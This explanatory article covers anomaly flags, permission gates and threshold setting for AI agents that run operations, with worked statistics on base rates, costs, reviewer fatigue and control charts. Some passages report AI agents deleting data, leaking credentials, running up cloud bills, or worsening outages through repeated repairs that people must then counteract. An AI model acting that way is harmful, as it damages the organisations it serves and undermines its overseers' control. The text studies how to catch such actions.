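# Anomaly Detection and Automated Validation in AI-Run Operations: False Alarms, Missed Errors and Human Trust

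## What are anomaly flags and validation gates, and how can they go wrong?

Anomaly detection automatically searches for events that depart from a system's normal pattern, such as a jump in failed requests to a website or a payment unlike any the customer has made before. Automated validation checks an action, a batch of data or a software release against set conditions before it goes ahead. Both techniques are older than today's AI, but they matter more in organisations that let AI agents (programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions) run software, security, clinical or financial work, because an agent can make a mistake faster, and across more machines, than a person could. Any such check will sometimes flag or block something harmless or miss something harmful, and the people who receive its output also make errors.

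*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes how an online shop's payment service can fail. A new release stores objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, the program stalls while it frees space, and payment calls slow down. The checkout service retries the slow calls, which adds traffic and makes the delays longer. Eventually the service violates its service-level objective, the standard of speed or availability that its owners have set, and customers abandon their orders.

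Suppose the shop has put an AI agent on call in place of an engineer. In the middle of the night, the share of failed requests stays above 2% for more than five minutes. This triggers a monitoring rule, which notifies the agent. (The numbers come from a sample rule in Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an account of how the company uses its own AI model to handle failures in its software-build system.) The agent reads the logs and the list of recent changes and proposes to restart the payment servers. An automated check tests the proposal. The restart then either runs at once or waits for a person to approve or deny it. In an example from Microsoft's *Run modes*, the documentation for an operations agent on the company's Azure cloud, the person sees a short message in which the agent reports high memory use, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and offers the choices Approve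 and Deny.

### Flags and gates

The notice in the night is a flag. It marks an event that looks abnormal but stops nothing, so if nobody reads it, the payment service goes on failing. The operator is whoever receives flags and decides what to do about them, which here is the agent. The check on the restart is a gate, because the restart cannot proceed until the check passes. A gate like this one, which applies to actions proposed by an AI agent, is called a permission gate.

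A gate can have more outcomes than yes and no. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) argues that the hard part of automated repair is now deciding whether a fix is safe enough to run, rather than coming up with one. Its design can run the fix, pass the matter to a person, collect more evidence, or deliberately do nothing.

Flags and gates both depend on a threshold, the score above which a detector raises a flag or a gate blocks. A 1% threshold in the shop's rule would notify the operator of the faulty release sooner, but also of many brief network faults. Exceptions involve a similar trade-off. Anthropic's sample rule excludes known deployment windows, which spares the operator notices about the usual blips after a release but would delay notice of a release that fails immediately.

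A gate covers only the actions someone has routed through it. In Microsoft's review mode, the two buttons appear for infrastructure operations such as a restart, but the agent can send emails and post messages without asking. A customer who wants a check on those has to add one. The run mode determines whether the agent must ask before acting, which is separate from whether its permissions let it reach a resource at all.

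### Checks before an action and checks after it

Google runs an agent called AI Operator as the first responder to alerts from its live services. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe its controls in *AI in SRE* (site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). The agent submits a plan to a separate control system instead of running commands directly. Before anything runs, the control system simulates the plan's effect in a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and looks for conflicting actions already in progress. If the risk score is high, an engineer has to approve the plan. After the action, the control system polls the servers to see whether the step worked. AI Operator waits for a set period and starts a new investigation if the alert persists. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for network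 operations, also places checks before and after the action. Fixed rules test every plan before execution, and a bad result triggers an automatic rollback to the previous state.

A check before an action can prevent harm altogether, but it has to rely on a prediction. A check after the action can use the real result, but any harm has already begun, so it helps most when someone can undo the step. For example, the shop loses only a minute to an unnecessary restart, whereas a leaked password can't be made secret again.

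The later check can also pass a bad fix. In the shop, the restart empties the cache, delays fall and the alert clears, but the faulty release is still running and memory begins to fill again. A check of only the error rate five minutes after the restart would pass this fix. The shop needs to go back to the earlier release. Even then, Zhao and colleagues consider recovery complete only when the service meets its objective again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state.

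AI can fill any role in this arrangement. In the shop, the agent's proposal is what gets checked, and the agent is also the operator because it received the flag. Another model can do the checking. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, several independent runs of a model must agree on critical decisions. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes a team at Amazon's coding tool Kiro whose agent sends ambiguous judgement calls to models from three providers and gathers more evidence when they disagree. Agreement between models is worth less if they miss the same errors, which is why Papapanagiotou and colleagues want strict isolation between the AI that writes code and the AI that tests or reviews it.

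### The four outcomes

In this example, the shop's monitoring tests each five-minute interval for a fault. The table shows invented counts for 10,000 intervals, or about five weeks.

| | Fault under way | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag raised | Correct alarm: 80 | False alarm: 198 | 278 |
| No flag | Miss: 20 | Correct silence: 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

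- The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- Recall is the share of harmful events that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20% is the miss rate.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the detector flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 80 of 278, or about 29%.

People often confuse precision with the false-alarm rate. An engineer who complains that seven in ten alerts are false is talking about precision, which is 30%. The same detector has a false-alarm rate of only 2%, meaning that it flags 2% of harmless intervals. Both figures are right because harmless intervals outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so flagging even 2% of them produces more false alerts than true ones.

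For a gate, the events in the table are proposed actions instead of intervals. A false alarm is then a false block, which stops a harmless action, and a miss lets a harmful action through.

Every cell depends on what the organisation counts as harmful. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines precision and recall in terms of "significant" events, which use up a large fraction of the error budget (the amount of failure the service-level objective allows). Abnormal events are not always harmful. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that a new feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic can look like a failure in the metrics. If a detector flags unusual traffic on the first day of a sale, the traffic is unusual, but the flag is still a false alarm for a shop that cares about lost orders and has lost none.

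### What each error costs

Most obviously, a false alarm takes up review time. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* treats a page, the message that summons an engineer, as a heavy demand on an employee because it interrupts work by day and perhaps sleep by night. A false block also delays work, and during an outage it may delay the fix. False alarms also draw attention away from other alerts. Engineers can miss a real page among the false ones, and irrelevant signals slow down the diagnosis of a real fault. People who get too many pages lose trust in them and begin to second-guess, skim or ignore them. This decline in attention is called alert fatigue, or approval fatigue when the alerts are requests for permission.

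Workarounds come last and do the most lasting damage. A tired team mutes the rule, raises the threshold until the rule hardly ever fires, or lets the agent act without approval, which stops the false alarms but also removes the protection.

The harm from a miss is whatever damage the undetected event causes. For the shop, that means lost orders and a longer outage. Missing an AI agent's harmful action can lead to a wider range of harm. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) sorts the consequences that users of AI coding agents have reported, including degraded systems, lost data, leaked credentials, legal exposure and bills for unneeded cloud capacity. The code behind the oversized bills had passed syntax checks, which tested whether it was well formed, but no check tested what it would cost to run.

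Misses are also harder to count than false alarms because they don't alert anyone. The team learns of a miss from a customer or an invoice, if at all. A team that tunes its detector by complaints will therefore hear mostly about false alarms. Finding misses takes a separate effort. Google, for example, has a system named Detectr that searches support requests, forums and social media for outages that its metrics did not catch.

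### AI agents as first responders

False alarms use up human attention, so one remedy is to send alerts first to an AI agent, which does not tire. Tane (2026) argues for this in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*. He says that thresholds are conservative because companies want to avoid waking engineers, and that alert fatigue comes from a system built to ration human attention. With an agent as first responder, he argues, a company could run thousands of checks instead of fifty. The agent would close false alarms and give its reasons, repair what it could, and page a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a product based on this idea.

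Parts of the proposal are already in use. Anthropic's model decides which alerts from the build system can wait until morning. The agent in Somarouthu's account received an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning and posted a diagnosis to the ticket in under 14 minutes. It has read-only access to the company's cloud accounts, and an engineer chose the next step. Google's AI Operator fixes minor incidents on its own, but an engineer must approve critical operations.

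Vendors describe giving agents even more freedom. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer whose agent is the first to handle most alerts and often fixes medium-severity problems before paging anyone. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes a NeuBird product that makes an agent the incident commander, the role that directs the response. The research literature is more cautious. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and found 14 that advise a person, six that investigate without changing anything, and two that can alter a running system within narrow limits.

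An agent in this role is a second filter, with its own false alarms and misses. Suppose it correctly closes 180 of the shop's 198 false alarms and wrongly closes four of the 80 correct ones. A person now sees 94 flags instead of 278, and about 81% of them are real. Recall has fallen from 80% to 76%, and the four lost faults are logged with plausible explanations. Tane's plan could make up the loss by making the first filter far more sensitive, but whether it would depends on how well the agent can tell cause from coincidence. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes this as a weakness of the company's model in incident work in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*. It is hard in the shop's case because the checkout service, full of retries, can look worse than the payment service that caused the trouble.

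In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein accepts that agents will fix many incidents but worries about the ones they cannot fix. Tane assumes that the agent will recognise its limit and call a person. Hochstein fears that it will try a repair, make matters worse, and try again. People would then join late and face a fault that was already too complex for the agents and has been further complicated by the agents' changes. They may even have to counteract agents that are still acting. He reasons that a controller able to handle more situations must itself be more complex, and therefore harder for people to understand when it fails. He thinks better models will not solve this, since they may become more capable without behaving more like a colleague. An earlier post on his blog Surfing Complexity, *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026), adds the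 problem of fixation, in which a lone responder clings to one wrong hypothesis and nobody is there to question it.

Google's design partly answers the objection. Engineers have an emergency control that pauses all agent actions, and AI Operator hands over its full investigation history when it escalates. But working out what the agents have done is harder than stopping them, and a long history takes time to read during an outage. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, Salter (2026) quotes Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs, who would avoid the problem by giving AI read-only access during incidents. That would prevent the worst case Hochstein describes, but it would also rule out the automatic repairs that make Tane's proposal attractive.

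### Ignoring correct flags and accepting wrong ones

Whichever design the shop adopts, a person remains in the loop and can make two opposite mistakes. They may ignore a correct flag after seeing many false ones (the "cry-wolf" effect), or accept a wrong one because the agent is usually right. For example, an engineer might approve a restart that will not help. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking. Acting on a wrong recommendation because of this bias is called a commission error, while failing to act on a problem because no flag appeared is called an omission error.

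Researchers distinguish two habits behind these failures. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alarm, and reliance means taking no precaution while it is silent. An engineer can have low compliance and high reliance, ignoring alarms but also assuming that the service is healthy when there is no alarm.

A team can dismiss an alarm and approve an agent's proposal on the same night without looking at the evidence for either, because the latency alarm has been wrong all month and the agent's proposals have been right. Overload encourages both responses, since dismissing and approving are each quicker than checking. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) argue that when submarine crews must watch a display of security alerts alongside their other duties, chronic overload can push an operator either to abandon the display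 or to rubber-stamp its output. A manager who notices only the rubber-stamping may add more approval prompts, which increase the load.

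## Where should the threshold be set?

Two organisations can run the same detector and need very different thresholds. The right setting depends on how well the detector separates harmful events from harmless ones, how rare harmful events are, how serious each type of error is, and how many flags a person can review before tiring. The usual starting point is signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals and psychologists later applied to perception and medical diagnosis.

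### Overlapping scores

A detector gives each event a score, and harmful events tend to score higher than harmless ones. Their scores usually overlap, so some errors are unavoidable. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure, a sign of glaucoma. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A clinic with a threshold of 30 misses the diseased eyes below 30 and raises false alarms on the healthy eyes above it. Lowering the threshold to 20 finds more disease but raises more false alarms. Raising it to 40 ends the false alarms but misses every diseased eye below 40.

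A detector's sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, relative to their spread. (Doctors use "sensitivity" to mean recall, a different quantity.) Recall alone can't show whether sensitivity or the threshold has changed, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on people who watch for rare signals. If recall falls, the observer may have become worse at telling signals from noise, or may have begun to demand more evidence. The false-alarm rate helps distinguish these explanations, since it rises when sensitivity declines and falls when the threshold goes up. An engineer can apply the same test to a detector that has started to miss faults.

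A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve but doesn't change the curve itself. In an example from Swets and colleagues, a clinic that acts when the probability of breast cancer is at least 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% finds 95 of every 100 cancers but wrongly alarms 50 of every 100 healthy women.

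Only better discrimination reduces both misses and false alarms, because it raises recall at every false-alarm rate. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which general radiologists read mammograms unaided and then, months later, with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, their recall rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept recall at 67% and cut the false-alarm rate to 8%.

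### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even a detector with a high curve can produce mostly false alarms if harm is rare, as the shop's monitoring did. Let *b* be the base rate, *R* recall and *F* the false-alarm rate. Harmful events that the detector flags make up a share *bR* of all events, and harmless events that it flags make up (1 − *b*)*F*. Precision is therefore

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

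This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given harm into the probability of harm given an alarm.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a recall of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for a permission gate that Anthropic has since made the default on several plans. If a gate with those rates checked 1,000,000 agent actions a day, and one in 10,000 were harmful, it would block 83 of the 100 harmful actions and about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision would be about 2%, or 83 of roughly 4,083 blocked actions.

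The first stage of that gate is a fast filter with a recall of 93.4% and a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. On its own, it would stop 93 harmful actions and about 85,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 0.11%. That is ten more harmful actions than the full gate stops, but also about 81,000 more harmless ones. The two differ in more than their threshold, because the full gate runs a second, slower check on whatever the filter stops. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is about 2.9 for the filter and 3.6 for the full gate.

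Overall accuracy is a misleading guide to setting the threshold. The full gate decides correctly on 99.6% of actions, but a gate that never blocked anything would be right 99.99% of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions against overall accuracy for this reason and recommends reporting recall at the chosen false-alarm rate. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long task. If errors are independent, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions under the full gate has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block.

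*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this arithmetic to computer security. Its hypothetical site has a few dozen computers, writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% reduces precision only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's performance more than recall does.

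Axelsson assumed that a security officer would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships. His arithmetic holds without that assumption, but it depends on what counts as one event. An intruder who uses a stolen account for a week leaves far more than the ten records his scenario assumes for each intrusion, and he acknowledged that the scenario fits such cases less well.

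The same argument applies outside computer security. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) had already shown that most warnings from a sensitive collision detector can be false because collisions are so rare. *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) reports an experiment with a simulated chemical plant in which only the base rate varied, from 5% to 80%. Recall stayed at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 40%, but precision rose from about 10% to about 90%. A vendor's precision figure is therefore a poor guide to the precision that a customer with a different base rate will get.

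One response is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. In the agent example, a block raises the probability that an action is harmful from 0.01% to about 2%. A second alarm with the same error rates would raise it to 81%, but only if its errors were independent of the first alarm's. Extra evidence may still not be enough. Swets and colleagues cite estimates from around 1990 for HIV screening of a company's employees, about 0.3% of whom carried the virus. Even after positive screening and confirmatory tests, the probability of infection was only 13%.

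### Setting the threshold by cost

Low precision does not prove that a threshold is wrong. If *p* is the probability that an event is harmful, flagging it carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it alone carries an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general version that also allows for the costs of correct decisions.

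Suppose a false block costs $10 and a miss costs $990. The optimal rule then blocks actions whose chance of being harmful is above 10/1,000, or 1%. If the gate blocks 100 actions that each have exactly a 1% chance, it will on average waste $10 on each of 99 harmless actions and save $990 on the harmful one, so it breaks even. Even with an optimal rule, then, about 99 of 100 flags right at the threshold are false. Flags with higher scores are right more often, so precision across all flags is above 1%.

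At these prices, a day of the earlier example costs the following:

| Policy | Harmful actions blocked | False blocks | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0 | 100 | $99,000 |
| Full gate | 83 | 4,000 | 17 | $57,000 |
| Fast filter alone | 93 | 85,000 | 7 | $856,000 |
| Block everything | 100 | 999,900 | 0 | $10 million |

The full gate saves more than it costs even though 98% of its blocks are false, while the fast filter alone costs far more than having no gate. This ranking depends equally on the cost of a miss and the cost of a false block. If a false block still costs $10, having no gate is cheapest when a miss costs less than about $480, and the fast filter is cheaper than the full gate when a miss costs more than about $78,000. A false block costs less if the agent looks for another route than if the block waits for an engineer.

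One threshold may not suit every event, because the stakes vary. Elkan describes a bank that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a genuine one. If the bank approves a payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is genuine and loses the whole amount when it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. A payment refused near either threshold is probably genuine. By the same logic, a gate should require less evidence to stop an agent from deleting a customer database than to stop it from restarting a server.

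### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule needs a real probability, and a detector's raw score may not be one. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the rule to alerts in a security operations centre (SOC). They first calibrate the scores so that, for example, about 30% of events with a score of 0.3 are attacks. They then set the cost of a missed attack at 10 and the cost of a false alarm at 1, which gives a threshold of about 9%. In their simulation, which involved no human analysts, this approach has a much lower cost than escalating only when the raw score reaches 0.7. The simulation changes the threshold and the calibration together, so it doesn't show how much calibration contributes.

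A score can also be wrong because the base rate in real use differs from the one in training. Developers often train detectors on data in which harmful examples are far more common than in real use. Elkan shows how to correct for this, provided that harmful and harmless actions each look the same as in training. Suppose half the training examples were harmful and the detector gives an action a 90% probability of harm. If only one real action in 10,000 is harmful, the corrected probability is about 0.09%, well below the 1% threshold. The detector's original score would have to exceed 99% to justify blocking the action.

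Organisations sometimes leave thresholds unchanged when the base rate shifts. Swets and colleagues found no published rationale for manufacturers' thresholds on HIV blood tests. Two of the tests were about equally accurate, but one had 95% recall and a 17% false-alarm rate, while the other had 92% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. The manufacturers had chosen the thresholds for screening donations, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood, and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. They also used the same thresholds for groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. Commercial weather forecasters, by contrast, had been setting thresholds according to the base rate and the consequences of errors since the 1970s.

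### Reviewers who tire

The analysis so far assumes that the burden of a flag does not depend on how many others there are. That is reasonable if a machine reviews the flags, but a person may read the tenth request of the day carefully and approve the three-hundredth by reflex. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that a person with an automated aid may outperform a person alone only when the aid's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

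Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this problem for AI agents. A guard, which is the scoring part of a permission gate, rates each proposed action from 0 to 100. Actions below the threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far, ℓ, and on the reviewer's capacity, *C*:

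*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's reliability is 100% for the first 25 reviews and then drops by two percentage points with each further review. It reaches 60% at the 45th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards. The formula does not include recovery after a rest.

Turan sorts actions into safe ones, ones that need approval and ones that a gate should block. Running them automatically carries penalties of 0, 5 and 50 respectively. Sending an action to a person carries no penalty if the action needs approval and a penalty of 1 otherwise. If the reviewer never tires, these penalties favour escalating almost everything, because the guard separates the hard cases poorly and the penalty for a serious miss is 50 times that for a false alarm. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would change this result.

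Fatigue changes it too. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that get through, whether the guard or the reviewer lets them pass:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard escalates all 125 actions in the test set to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, about 60 reviews take place at the 20% floor. If it escalates 80 of them (64%), only about 15 do. Escalating fewer actions lets some dangerous ones run unreviewed, but the reviewer catches enough of the others to more than make up for it.

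This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Turan chose the curve's slope and floor rather than fitting them to data, and measured no human reviewers. The test set also consists mostly of hard cases, and 83 of its 125 actions are dangerous. Where one action in 10,000 is harmful, nearly all of a reviewer's work would come from harmless actions, so the 64% figure can't be used to decide how much a real gate should escalate. If reviewers do tire, though, each needless escalation still uses attention the reviewer may need later for a dangerous action. Turan credits the idea of a fatiguing reviewer to FALCON, a method by Zhang and colleagues, and the idea of a workload limit to DeCCaF, by Alves and colleagues.

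*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 experimental study in which selective escalation raised recall by about 15% over blanket oversight at a false-alarm rate of 1%, though the gain may not hold at other thresholds.

Review capacity may therefore limit the threshold before cost does. If each block in the earlier example took two minutes to review, the full gate would need 17 people working eight-hour days, and the fast filter alone would need about 355. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

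### Numbers that organisations rarely have

All these calculations depend on the base rate of harmful actions, which is hard to measure when harm is rare. If one action in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in 10,000, the full gate's precision would be 17% instead of 2%. Checking a random sample of the allowed actions would reveal little about the base rate, because only about one in 59,000 of them is harmful, and a team that reviewed 10,000 would probably find none.

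Recall is uncertain for the same reason. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test its gate on. The gate missed 17% of them, or about nine, which is statistically compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests planting known errors among the requests people review and counting how many they catch. A team can create as many test cases as it wants this way, but they cover only the kinds of error someone thought to plant, and they don't show how often real errors occur.

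The cost of a miss is even harder to estimate, since it may range from a minute's downtime to a leaked customer database, and a few very large losses can dominate the average. Even simple cost tables can contain mistakes. Elkan found one in a widely used set of German credit data, which assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. The two entries should be equal, because the bank has the same cash after either refusal. The table counts the lost profit on a good customer as a cost of refusing, although that profit is already the benefit of approving. A team could make a similar mistake with a gate by counting review time only for false blocks, when correct blocks also take time to review.

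Finally, someone has to decide which events were harmful. Swets and colleagues note that the only reliable way to learn whether a metal test piece contains a crack is to destroy it, so it can't be used to test another inspector. Gates have a related problem, because a blocked action never runs and its harm remains a matter of judgement. Turan labelled all 125 test actions himself, then had a language model label them in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The three roles' agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and their majority view matched Turan's label 74% of the time. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, and each of these would count as a false alarm for a guard that escalated everything.

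## How do live detectors decide that something is abnormal?

A live detector computes a score from a stream of readings, such as error rates, response times or memory use, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The methods range from a limit that an engineer sets by hand to a language model that reads everything an AI agent did. Most have a setting for the false alarm rate, but the actual rate matches it only if the readings fit the method's assumptions, and in live systems they often don't.

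### Fixed limits and error budgets

The shop's rule, which notifies the operator when more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes, combines a fixed limit with a required duration. Raising either number reduces false alarms, but Google's guidance on alerts advises against relying on a longer duration. A total outage has to last as long as a mild one before the alert fires, and one minute below the limit resets the timer. If a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, an alert with a ten-minute requirement never fires, although each failure uses almost 12% of the month's error budget. Similarly, the shop's rule would not fire during repeated four-minute outages.

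Dropping the duration can instead produce too many alerts. A service with a target of 99.9% success over 30 days may fail 0.1% of its requests. A rule that alerts whenever the error rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1% could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its target, because ten minutes at that rate use only 0.02% of the failures allowed over the 30 days.

Google recommends alerting on how fast the service is using its budget. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the rate that the target allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the 30 days, or 720 hours. A burn rate *B* that lasts *T* hours therefore uses

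share of budget = *B* × *T* / 720.

A burn rate of 14.4 for one hour uses 14.4/720, or 2%. For a 99.9% target, it means that 1.44% of requests are failing, and at that pace the whole budget would last 50 hours. The suggested starting point is a set of three rules:

| Burn rate | Error rate | Window | Budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1.44% | 1 hour | 2% | Page an engineer |
| 6 | 0.6% | 6 hours | 5% | Page an engineer |
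| 1 | 0.1% | 3 days | 10% | Open a ticket for a working day |

The slower rules catch burn rates just below the fast rule's limit. With a single limit of 36, for example, a burn rate of 35 would never raise an alert, yet it would use up the budget in 20.5 hours.

A one-hour window also keeps the alert on long after the errors stop. Suppose 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The one-hour average passes 1.44% after about six minutes, then stays above it for most of an hour after the last error, because the bad minutes are still inside the window. An engineer who has already fixed the fault can't tell from the alert that the fix worked. Google therefore also requires the average over the last five minutes to exceed 1.44%. That average drops below the threshold within about five minutes of the last error, and the alert stops. A five-minute window alone could set off alerts for losses too small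 to matter, since five minutes at a burn rate of 14.4 use less than 0.2% of the budget.

These rules fail when traffic is low. If a service gets ten requests an hour, one failure makes the hourly error rate 10%, or 100 times what a 99.9% target allows. That one failure uses 13.9% of the month's error budget and pages someone immediately. Engineers can add artificial requests to steady the error rate, but if a fault affects only real users, the successful artificial requests hide it. With a loose target, the rules can miss real outages. At a 90% target, even a total outage uses only 1.4% of the budget in an hour, so an alert that requires 2% in that time can never fire.

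### Control charts

Burn-rate alerts need an agreed target, and most metrics, such as the number of open database connections, have none. For these metrics, a detector can learn what is normal from past readings. The control chart, which Walter Shewhart proposed in the 1920s, has a centre line at the average and limits three standard deviations (a measure of spread, written σ or "sigma") above and below it. The detector flags any reading outside these limits.

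If normal readings follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them fall more than three standard deviations from the mean by chance. Limits set at that distance produce one false alarm in about 370 checks, according to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. One metric checked every minute would produce about four false alarms a day, and 1,000 metrics would produce nearly 3,900.

Widening the limits to five standard deviations would cut false alarms to about one a day, but the chart would miss more real changes. If a metric's average rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the three-sigma chart takes 44 readings on average to flag the change. The five-sigma chart would take about 31,600, which is 22 days at one reading a minute.

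Even the 0.27% rate assumes that readings follow a bell curve. Counts of rare events don't, because they have a long tail on the high side. For a count that averages 0.8, NIST puts the chance of exceeding the upper three-sigma limit at 0.9%, nearly seven times the bell-curve figure for that side. The rate can also be wrong if the team estimated the limits from too little data. Shewhart's rule of thumb was at least 25 samples of four readings each.

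Some users add rules for suspicious runs, such as eight readings in a row on the same side of the centre line. Using all of these rules detects drift sooner but raises the false alarm rate from one in 371 readings to one in 92.

### Slow drift

The shop's faulty release fills memory gradually, so each reading is only slightly higher than the last. A control chart judges each reading alone and misses the pattern. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses instead. For each reading *x*, it computes

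*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + *x* − average − *k*)

and raises a flag when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* lets ordinary noise drain away, and a usual choice is half the shift that the team wants to catch. A second sum tracks falls. If the average rises by one standard deviation and *k* is half of one, *S* grows by about half a standard deviation per reading and passes a limit of five after roughly ten readings.

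The table shows the average number of readings before a flag, based on NIST's figures. The CUSUM column in NIST's handbook covers only rises, so the first row uses half the handbook's figure of 930 to allow for the second sum, for falls.

| Lasting change in the average | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5σ, *h* = 5σ) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 371 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 30 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
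| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small changes much faster than a plain three-sigma limit and gives slightly fewer false alarms. It is slower only when the change is large. In the handbook's worked example, the average jumps by about five standard deviations at the thirteenth reading, and the CUSUM chart signals at the fourteenth, one reading later than a three-sigma limit would have.

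An exponentially weighted moving average works similarly. Each new average is λ times the latest reading plus (1 − λ) times the previous average, so old readings gradually lose influence. A small λ keeps that influence for longer, which suits slow drift. With λ = 1, only the latest reading counts, as in a control chart. Both methods detect any lasting change, even a harmless one. If the shop gains customers, its memory use will also climb, and a CUSUM chart will flag that growth as readily as the leak.

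### Thresholds from extreme values

A team could set the limit from past readings instead of assuming that they follow a bell curve. To get one false alarm in 10,000 readings, it would set the limit at the level that one past reading in 10,000 exceeded. But it would need well over 10,000 normal readings to place that limit reliably, and it still couldn't tell from them how high a rarer reading might go.

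Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. Under mild conditions, the readings above a high level follow nearly the same family of curves, whatever the rest of the data look like. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, built a detector called SPOT on this result. It takes about 1,000 initial readings, sets a preliminary level *t* that 2% of them exceed, and fits a curve to the amounts by which those 20 or so readings exceed it. The curve has a scale σ and a shape γ, where a larger γ means a heavier tail. The user chooses a risk *q*, the acceptable chance that a reading exceeds the final threshold, and SPOT computes

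threshold = *t* + (σ/γ) × ((*qn*/*N*)^−γ − 1),

where *n* is the number of readings and *N* the number above *t*.

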